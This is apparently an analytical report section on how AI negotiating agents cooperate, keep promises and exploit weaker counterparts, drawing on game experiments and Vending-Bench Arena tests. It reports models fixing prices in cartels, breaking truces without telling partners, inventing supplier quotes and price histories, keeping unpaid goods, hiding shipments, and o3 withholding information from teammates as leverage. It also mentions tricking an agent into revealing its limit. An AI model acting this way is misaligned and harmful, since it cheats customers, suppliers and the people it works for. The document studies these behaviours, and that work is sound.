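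Participants became much more willing to accept unfair offers when the model's points could go to another person. Fu and colleagues suggest that refusing no longer felt like punishing a machine, because it could also hurt somebody. This setup is closer to most commercial negotiations, where an agent bargains for a firm or a person. An agent might therefore get people to accept worse terms by reminding them of the person it represents.

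Another possible explanation is that some participants may have thought they would receive the points of the agent they were facing, which would give them a selfish reason to accept an offer that favoured it. To avoid prompting people to be kind, the researchers didn't say outright that these points might go to someone else. They told participants only that their own pay could depend on an AI agent's earnings.

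Fu and colleagues also cite two studies in which people did worse, or conceded more readily, against a machine. Shen and Jin (2024) found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers negotiating with language models as suppliers. In most conditions the outcomes resembled those of negotiations between two people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers, the models got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

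## Cooperation and promise-keeping in more capable models

Most of the negotiations described so far ended when the agents agreed on terms. In practice, someone then has to deliver the goods or pay for them. Suppose, in the two-item example, that A starts with Y and B starts with X. They agree to swap, but nobody enforces the agreement, so each then chooses whether to hand over its item.

| | B delivers X | B keeps X |
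|---|---|---|
| **A delivers Y** | 8, 7 | 0, 10 |
| **A keeps Y** | 10, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two agents that care only about this one deal would both break the agreement.

Greater capability could make agents more or less likely to cooperate and keep promises. A capable agent is more likely to identify when breaking a promise would lose it future deals, but also when it wouldn't. Much depends on the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave rather than what it can do.

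### Reasoning and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that reason step by step cooperate more than models that don't. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. If all seven belong to one group, each token in the pot returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it and 1.37 in total to the other six.

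Agents could choose a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Where sanctions were allowed, a member could spend one token to take three from another member, or to give another member one. Agents received a further 20 tokens for this stage. Including these, each would finish a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

If one agent contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything, it finishes with about 67 tokens and each of the others finishes with 47. If each of the six then spends one token to punish it, the free-rider drops to 49 and would have done better by contributing. The punishment takes only six tokens from the group, but each member would prefer that the others spend them.

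In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

| Model | Reasons step by step | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
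| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini's explanation was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Higher contributions did not always bring higher payoffs. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than any reasoning model but earned less than three of the five reasoning set-ups. With high effort, o3-mini's contributions would have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens, but the average payoff was 37, less than if nobody had contributed. Under the rules of the game, the difference must have been lost to punishment, which destroys four tokens for every one spent, so punishment removed more than cooperation had added.

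The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups of models differ in many other ways. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, but its high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The agents couldn't talk, and their names changed every round, so they couldn't make promises or build reputations.

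### Unable or unwilling

A group can also fail because its members don't understand how to cooperate. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language models shared a resource that they could exhaust. According to a summary by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions. An agent that can't work out how today's use affects what will be left next month can't limit its use to a sustainable amount, even if it is trying to cooperate. Greater capability should help prevent this kind of failure.

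In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found a way to distinguish agents that can't cooperate from agents that won't. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it completed. Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted each task immediately completed 204 tasks.

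The researchers then automated one half of each exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer them, so a poor result suggests they were unwilling to. When a program truthfully answered every request, the agents still had to ask for the right information and submit their work, so a poor result suggests they were unable to. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of 204 for six of the eight models.

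| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at getting what it needed. o3 showed the opposite pattern, doing almost perfectly when help was guaranteed but very badly when the group depended on its willingness to help. Its written reasoning supports this interpretation, since about 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

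In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 was also the toughest haggler. Refusing to give anything away for free can help a seller, but it only wasted value in the experiment above, where the agents had nothing to bargain over. Two experiments are too few to show that the same habit caused both results.

A $1,000 bonus for each piece of information sent nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed, but only to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best procedure, without any bonus, raised the number by 83%. For GPT-5-mini, spelling out the procedure worked better than the bonus and roughly doubled the number of tasks completed.

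The results for o3-mini suggest that the method doesn't separate the two causes perfectly. The model completed half of the possible tasks when it made its own requests but only 17% when a program made them. Unwillingness alone shouldn't make a model do worse when others ask more often, and o3-mini had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. Perhaps it coped badly with the number of automatic requests, which would be a failure of ability.

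Yadav and colleagues report that capability doesn't predict how well a group performs, with a correlation of 0.16. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but capable models may still usually cooperate better than less capable ones.

### How much dispositions differ

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers playing 38 standard games, most of them for ten rounds. The models were fairly similar in games that reward coordination or thinking ahead, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

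The table also shows how often a model cooperated depending on what the other player had just done.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

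Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation still varied widely among models from the same developer. OpenAI's models cooperated between 1.5% and 53.7% of the time, which is most of the range for all 25 models. Between generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's Flash models.

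A firm that replaces its agent with a newer version may therefore get one with a different disposition. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would roughly double defections, from about 50% to 94% of choices. Affonso overstates this risk by warning of a 33-fold increase, which is actually the size of the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Within a generation, larger models cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini or Nano. These results match GovSim's and are evidence against the idea that capable models are generally less cooperative.

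The models' scores aren't fully comparable because the models faced different opponents. Nine of the more advanced models, including Opus 4.6, faced only fixed programs and played each one once per game. The 16 others, mostly cheaper models, also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will score higher if it meets more cooperative opponents. But that can't explain most of the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, because GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated even after its opponent had.

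The final round is the closest these games come to testing whether an agent keeps its word when the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, while people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Since Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, many of its own defections in that round may have been retaliation.

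Gemini's overall rate could mislead anyone who plans to rely on it for a last delivery. Its pattern makes strategic sense, because cooperation benefits an agent only while the other side can still punish defection. A principal dealing with such an agent could protect itself by keeping future business possible or by holding back part of the payment.

### When agents remember more

Repeated dealing is supposed to support cooperation, since an agent that remembers a broken promise can punish whoever broke it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models in four games. Groups of two or three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that the game would continue.

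The agents mostly defected when they saw no history of past rounds. Seeing two past rounds usually made cooperation much more common, but cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows three of the larger declines.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
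| Llama-4-Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

In the trust game, Gemma's reward also fell by about 40%. Liu and colleagues think a single defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the visible history and encourages more retaliation. They tested this by replacing the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length.

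They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, taken only from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including the three it wasn't trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think further ahead. Stopping the models from reasoning before they chose often made the decline smaller, which fits the public goods results.

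A long memory doesn't always reduce cooperation, which stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten combinations however much history the agents could see. Still, the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Affonso both suggest that many models return cooperation but hardly ever forgive. Two agents with a perfect record of their dealings could therefore stay stuck in a dispute that began with one late delivery.

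### Agreements at other people's expense

None of these games let the agents make promises in words, but agents do make them in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs. In the single-player version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to each other.

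In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against one another. The models agreed to stop undercutting each other, then broke some of these agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts don't show how reliably each model kept its agreements, because a model that makes more of them has more to break.

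Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Meanwhile, both of Kimi's rivals kept their prices low. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

Breaking truces didn't clearly increase earnings. Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a business alone, averaging $11,182 to Sol's $9,619, but finished slightly behind it in the Arena. Results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. Kimi may have done badly because its rivals deceived it, or because it was worse at running a business. Running the same three models with no way to make agreements would help distinguish these explanations.

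Customers were better off when a price truce failed. Suppose a bottle of water costs the sellers $1. If they compete, they charge $2 and sell 100 bottles, for a profit of $100. If they agree to charge $3, they sell 80 and make $160. The 80 customers who still buy pay $80 more in total, and the 20 who stop buying lose about $10 of benefit in total, assuming the most they would pay is spread evenly between $2 and $3.

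| | Sellers | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the price agreement | +$60 | −$90 | −$30 |

The agreement, like the petrol stations' high prices, is an improvement only if one ignores the customers. An agent that undercuts its partners breaks its word but gives customers a lower price. Whether promise-keeping is desirable therefore depends on what the agents have promised and who is harmed if they keep their word.

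Futurism reports that in an earlier Arena run, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Calvano and co-authors had already shown in 2020 that pricing programs trained by reinforcement learning could settle on collusive prices without anyone programming them to. Such learned collusion needs no explicit agreement, but the vending agents negotiated theirs in words, which leaves a record that an investigator could read.

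Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. According to TechRepublic, it later proposed setting price floors and dividing up the products anyway. TechFeed reports that it also started wholesaling without being instructed to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers to get lower prices, and it paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

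Andon Labs' other tests show no steady change from one version to the next:

- In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier Claude models but also made less money.
- In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.
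- In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models, though all three deceived suppliers.

The September results include broken agreements as well as bluffs. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from the supplier. A model that refuses to fix prices can therefore still cheat its suppliers.

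Honesty towards customers also does not seem to require lower profits. GPT-6 Sol finished the September Arena with an average of $10,530, more than any of the July models, without joining a cartel. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but the result shows that a model can do well in this market without colluding.

TechFeed notes an apparent conflict with Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Both results could be right, because an agent told to make as much money as possible against rivals has incentives that a standard safety test may not include. A model may also behave in a simulated market in ways it would avoid in a real one. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson objects that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulated market from a real one.

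### Whether simple games predict behaviour in negotiation

The evidence so far is too weak to establish that a model's cooperation is unrelated to how much it demands when bargaining. Affonso argues that a cooperation score doesn't show how an agent would bargain, since models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total in bargaining games whether or not they cooperated elsewhere. But those games involved only the 16 mostly cheaper models, and none of the models that cooperated about 70% of the time. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models tended to demand less than OpenAI's newest ones, which suggests some connection.

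Even simple games can give conflicting results about the same model. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in the public goods game and one of the steadiest cooperators in the memory experiments. But in Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% after a defection. This may be because Liu and colleagues told agents to aim for long-term rewards and said another round was almost certain, whereas Affonso's agents knew when the game would end.

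Negotiation also requires skills that these games leave out, because negotiators may have to discover which outcome is best for both sides. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can see that outcome and only have to choose it. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in almost every opening round of Affonso's games, but two copies of it wasted a lot of value in *PieArena*'s job negotiation.

A high cooperation score can be a warning sign for outsiders. Two sellers that could undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they cooperate, buyers pay more. Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models and also organised the water cartel. One example can't show that cooperative models collude more, but it shows that cooperating with the other player is different from concern for everyone affected.

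Simple games are probably most informative about what happens after a deal, because the choice to deliver or defect is much like the one in the swap at the start of this section. A good test would have the same models negotiate swaps in ordinary language, with nobody to enforce them, and then choose whether to deliver. Researchers could include a final deal with no future business at stake and compare each model's record of delivering with its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. They could also include deals that harm a third party, where refusing or breaking the deal wouldn't count as a failure to cooperate.

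## Rules and information that protect the weaker party

A principal with a weak agent can't choose how capable or cooperative the other side's agent is, but the setting of the negotiation may be easier to change. In one version of their study, Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than their other games, which suggests that the same gap may do more damage in some settings than in others.

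### A second seller

Suppose a seller can supply a good for 40 and a buyer values it at 100. A sale at any price in between creates a surplus of 60. If the seller's agent is much more skilled than the buyer's, the price may end up close to 100.

If another seller enters with a cost of 50, it can gain by undercutting any price above 50, so the cheaper seller has to lower its price to about 50 to keep the sale. The buyer then gains about 50 and the seller about 10. The joint gain is still 60, but the buyer's share has risen from almost nothing to 83%, even though its agent is no better than before.

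The rival has raised the buyer's disagreement point from 0 to 50, so even a skilled negotiator has only 10 left to win. If the buyer's agent reveals that its principal would pay 100, the cheaper seller still can't charge that much. The buyer could also avoid haggling by asking both sellers for a sealed price and buying from the cheaper one at the other's price. Since a seller's own price doesn't affect what it is paid if it wins, each does best by stating its true cost, and the buyer again pays 50.

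This protection depends on the rival's cost. If that cost were 90, the price could rise to 90. The protection disappears if the rival has only one item and sells it to someone else.

Search costs can undo it too. Suppose both sellers charge 50, and a buyer who has already contacted one must spend 2 to contact the other. Either seller can then charge 52 without losing the buyers who came to it first. Once both charge 52, each can charge 54, and the price can gradually rise towards 100 even with two sellers. Agents that can contact hundreds of sellers for almost nothing should make this less likely, unless firms respond by making their prices harder to compare, as Shahidi and colleagues feared.

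Finally, the sellers can collude. If both agree to charge 90, a second quote doesn't help the buyer. The vending-machine agents made agreements like this, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

Project Deal had 69 participants, but many of their belongings were one of a kind. Somebody who wanted the broken folding bike couldn't get a price for it from another seller. That may be one reason the stronger model still got better prices in a market with so many traders.

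### When more information leads to fewer deals

Competition also needs a procedure that lets sellers undercut each other. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each trading one unit. Each of the six submitted one price at the same time as the others and couldn't revise it. A program then matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

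In the auctions, agents with coarse information knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked, while agents with full information knew everybody's exact figures. Agents also had either coarse or full information when they bargained over one item or traded several resources. In bargaining, the coarse information was only whether a price existed that would benefit both sides. The table shows how results changed when five of the models, each playing against copies of itself, moved from coarse to full information. The figures for trade and auctions are percentages of the largest possible joint gain. The bargaining score is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal.

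| Model | Trade | Bargaining | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 → 88.4 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9 → 91.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 → 90.8 | 0.71 → 0.83 | fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 → 85.6 | rose | 93.6 → 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | fell | rose | 94.6 → 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4 → 62.1 |

Full information lowered the joint gain in auctions for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents' prices still ranked the traders almost perfectly, so the resulting pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gain. But many of those pairs didn't trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With full information, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

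A trade between the seller with a cost of 40 and the buyer with a value of 100 would create a surplus of 60. If the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, it may ask for 60 for fear of losing the sale. If it knows the buyer would pay 100, it may ask for 85, while a buyer that knows the seller's cost may bid 55. They then fail to trade and lose the surplus because each tried to take most of it.

This doesn't contradict the theory that private information makes bargaining inefficient. Sharing the information removes one cause of failure but leaves the other, the incompatible demands of the 60/40 game. Any price from 40 to 100 would work if both parties named it, but they have no way to know which to name. The failures also lose more than those in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer equilibrium, where the parties miss only the sales with the smallest gains. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions,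 nine models lost joint gain in the markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade was worth 35 to 50.

A different procedure might prevent much of this. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that simulated traders naming random prices captured nearly all the available gains in a double auction with continuous bidding, when a rule stopped them from trading at a loss. Those traders had many chances to find a partner, whereas the language models had one.

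### The last offer

In one-on-one bargaining, full information often produced more deals but on worse terms for one side. When GPT-5.1 could exchange up to four messages with a copy of itself, it reached agreement 93.3% of the time with full information and 70% without it. The average score among completed deals fell from 0.84, which corresponds to a 70/30 split, to 0.24, or about 94/6. If every deal had been split that way, the disadvantaged side's average gain, counting failed negotiations as zero, would have fallen from 21% of the surplus to about 6%.

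The weaker side was usually the one that spoke second. With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it. Fully informed GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they made that offer and 0.4% when they received it. With six messages the gap was smaller, and they got 74.5% when they spoke first and 32.6% when they spoke second.

Longer talks helped less than they might have, perhaps because the side that spoke first also made the last offer. GPT-5.1 seems to have used this position. In six-message talks, it held out until the last possible offer in 17 of 30 cases with full information, compared with 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of those 17 cases, it demanded more than in its previous proposal.

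Other models responded differently to the extra messages. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's score among completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they didn't. To balance deals, a platform could allow several counteroffers and toss a coin to decide who makes the last one. That would spread the advantage more fairly across many negotiations, though not within any one.

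Information by itself does little for a party that can't use it. Erdogan and colleagues tested two-message talks in which the buyer made an offer and the seller could only accept or refuse. They compared giving both sides coarse information with giving the seller alone exact information, so that it knew how much the buyer could pay. With exact information, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten models.

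### What counts as extraction in a trade

The payoffs complicate the trading results, which appear to show that information helps agents exploit each other. In each two-resource market, each agent holds mostly what the other prefers. In one market, A has three units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 5 and Y at 95, while B values X at 55 and Y at 45. The agents can't pay each other money.

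| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| A gives 3 X for 2 Y | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| A gives 3 X for 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the gain of the side making it while lowering both the other side's gain and the joint gain. If A proposes the first trade and B replies with the second, B's reply is extractive by this definition. But the first trade gives B only a tenth of the joint gain, and the second is the Nash solution among trades of whole units, so B hasn't exploited A if the Nash solution is the baseline.

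Full information made such counteroffers more common for several models. When two copies of GPT-6 Sol traded in the markets where B had more room for counteroffers, full information raised B's gain by 11.1% of the largest possible joint gain and lowered A's by 22.5%. The trade with the largest joint gain in those markets gives B about 23% of it on average. With only rankings, GPT-6 Sol captured nearly all of the possible gain, so it must have been making something close to that trade. Exact values therefore probably made its trades more equal but less efficient. Both agents were the same model, so A's loss isn't a case of a stronger agent exploiting a weaker one.

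The results suggest that exact values help most when agents struggle to find good trades. GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Sol captured over 97% of the possible gain using rankings alone, so they had little left to discover and more reason to fight over the division. GPT-6 Luna rose from 68.9% with rankings to 79.0% with exact values. With ten resources instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, and GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Agents can also learn what they need by talking. When GPT-5.1 knew only its own values, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased its joint gain by 30.6 percentage points, compared with only 2.8 points when it had full information.

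*LLM based agents in supply chain games* similarly found that sharing information among only some firms could benefit the whole system about as much as full transparency.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with one another. In auctions, all six pairings scored 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points lower with full information, so the problem there isn't confined to copies of one model. In bargaining, every pairing scored higher with full information when the surplus was small. When the surplus was large, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored lower. These are the closest tests of how disclosure works between unequal agents, but the reported scores average across role assignments, so they don't show whether the weaker model in a pair lost more.

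The researchers instructed the agents to maximize their own gain and set reasoning effort to low. Agents with gentler instructions or more reasoning effort might use what they know less aggressively.

### Mediators

Exact values might be more useful to a mediator than to the bargaining parties. In 30 of the two-resource markets, Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a mediator. It proposed one trade meant to maximise the joint gain, and each side privately accepted or refused it. With exact values, the mediator came close to the largest possible joint gain for all four models tested. Agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values. When only rankings or less information was available, direct bargaining worked better than mediation, because the agents could learn about each other while bargaining.

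A mediator with this goal doesn't necessarily protect the weaker party. In the market above, it should propose three X for three Y, which gives A 270 and B 30. B can refuse a loss, but it may have to accept a very small gain. A mediator told to maximise the product of the gains would instead propose three X for two Y, which reduces the joint gain by 50. Whoever writes the mediator's instructions therefore chooses a fairness baseline.

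The experiment also gave the mediator everybody's true values. Real principals would have to report their own, and a principal who expects the mediator to even out the gains has a reason to understate how much a trade is worth to them. The result shows that a well-informed mediator can find good trades, but the experiment didn't test whether a mediator could get honest reports.

### Contracts and punishment

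Enforcement solves a different problem, which is that agents can agree on good terms and then not deliver. In the unenforced swap of X and Y in the previous section, each side did better by keeping its item, so both kept theirs and ended up with (2, 3) instead of (8, 7). To prevent this, each side could first place a deposit of 4 with a third party, who would give it to the other side if the depositor failed to deliver.

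| | B delivers X | B keeps X |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers Y** | 8, 7 | 4, 6 |
| **A keeps Y** | 6, 4 | 2, 3 |

Delivering is now better for each side whatever the other does, so the joint payoff rises from 5 to 15. But larger deposits could also enforce a harsher deal. If A's agent had persuaded B's agent to pay almost 4 on top of the swap, a deposit of 7 from B would bind B to a deal that leaves it barely better off than before. Contracts protect the weaker party from betrayal, but they don't reduce the advantage a stronger agent has in setting the terms.

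Punishment had mixed results in experiments with language models. In the public goods game, it could reduce payoffs by more than cooperation raised them. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents punished more selectively, which raised the joint payoff and protected the punishing agent. But a principal needs a fairly capable agent to use this strategy.

Reputation could let weak agents benefit when others punish cheats. A buyer's agent that can't spot a cheat may still be able to look up whether a seller delivered last time. This works only if sellers can't return under a new name, and a good delivery record doesn't show whether the seller's prices were fair.

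### Refusing bad deals automatically

A much simpler safeguard is a program that blocks any deal worse for the principal than no deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. A program that compared the price with the budget would have caught this.

Erdogan and colleagues built such a check into their bargaining game. In 270 negotiations with copies of itself, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a deal that would have cost its principal money, and the check stopped it each time. In 11 of these cases, the model recommended refusing the deal in its written explanation.

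In one blocked deal, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4. The buyer accepted a price of 55, which would have given the seller a gain of 20 and the buyer a loss of 13.6. Stopping the deal protected the buyer, but the talks had reached their message limit, so the 6.4 that a sale would have created was lost. A check that returned the agent to the table with a warning could have protected the buyer and preserved that gain.

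The check needs an accurate figure to compare the deal with. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers' losses usually came from overestimating their sales. A simple spending limit wouldn't catch that mistake, but a program that calculated expected sales would.

Such checks don't prevent ordinary exploitation, because a seller can still charge 99 to a buyer who values the good at 100. Telling the agent the limit can even hurt the principal, because the other party can trick the agent into revealing it, as Inject+Voss showed. A principal could instead give the limit only to the checking program and give the agent a lower target, though the agent might then miss some worthwhile deals between the two figures.

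*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives a reason to build such safeguards in advance. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to supervise them in real time.

### Knowing and choosing the agents

Haiku users in Project Deal didn't know that others had a stronger model. If they had known, they might have paid for an upgrade, set firmer limits or stayed out of the market. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on *The Automated but Risky Game*, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, and that this might require a policy change.

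A principal who learns that the other side has a stronger agent can take precautions, but a strong agent can use the same information to press harder. A firm that knows which model its customers use could also train an agent to exploit that model, as Piche and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-120B. It may be safer to tell people how well an agent performs as a buyer or a seller than to tell every counterpart which version it is. A model's name is also a poor guide to how well it bargains, as Qwen3-Max's very different results in the two roles show.

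Giving everyone access to equally capable agents would directly address the gap in ability. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, warn that agents will also differ in computing power, data, tools and budgets. Their evidence that abler agents get better deals is the study by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, so it isn't independent support. They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain far more often than people could, so small disadvantages would add up. At Project Deal's estimated loss of $2.45 per purchase, a household whose weaker agent made 300 purchases a year would lose about $735.

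Project Deal suggests that equal access to capable agents could protect the weaker party, since the two sides' advantages almost cancelled out when both had Opus. It won't always work as well, and it barely helped the buyer in *Used Car Salesbots?*. It also doesn't give a poor tenant more time to find a flat.

The main objection is that the cost recurs whenever a better model comes out. Krier's publicly funded basic agents would set a minimum, but a rich firm could still buy something better or run more copies. Paying for preparation may be a cheaper way to narrow the gap, because the extra software in *PieArena* helped weaker models most.

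Limiting the stronger party's agent instead would lose whatever value its ability adds. In the two-item example, A's better agent could raise A's payoff from 2 to 11 and B's from 3 to 4, so banning it could leave both worse off. A ban helps B only if the agent would have pushed B's payoff below 3. Rules on how the value is divided, such as a mediator's proposal or a competing quote, can protect B without giving up the better allocation.

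### What an agent owes the other side

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), the company wanted to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* adds that Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how an agent can judge whether others are reliable without becoming increasingly suspicious. The account comes from people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

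Some of the duties under discussion would protect the agent's own user. In its report on Project Swap, Anthropic compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price and pass licensing exams. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the report suggests that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. A duty to look for the best price would require a buyer's agent to check with a second seller, which could protect a user whose agent haggles poorly more than better haggling would.

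Duties to the other side are harder to justify to the person paying for the agent, but they may not make that person's results much worse. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they would like. Realtid reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved results by six times as much. The cooperative agents sometimes took a less preferred book so that nobody went without, according to NDTV Profit. People may be less willing to accept such sacrifices when their agent is negotiating a salary.

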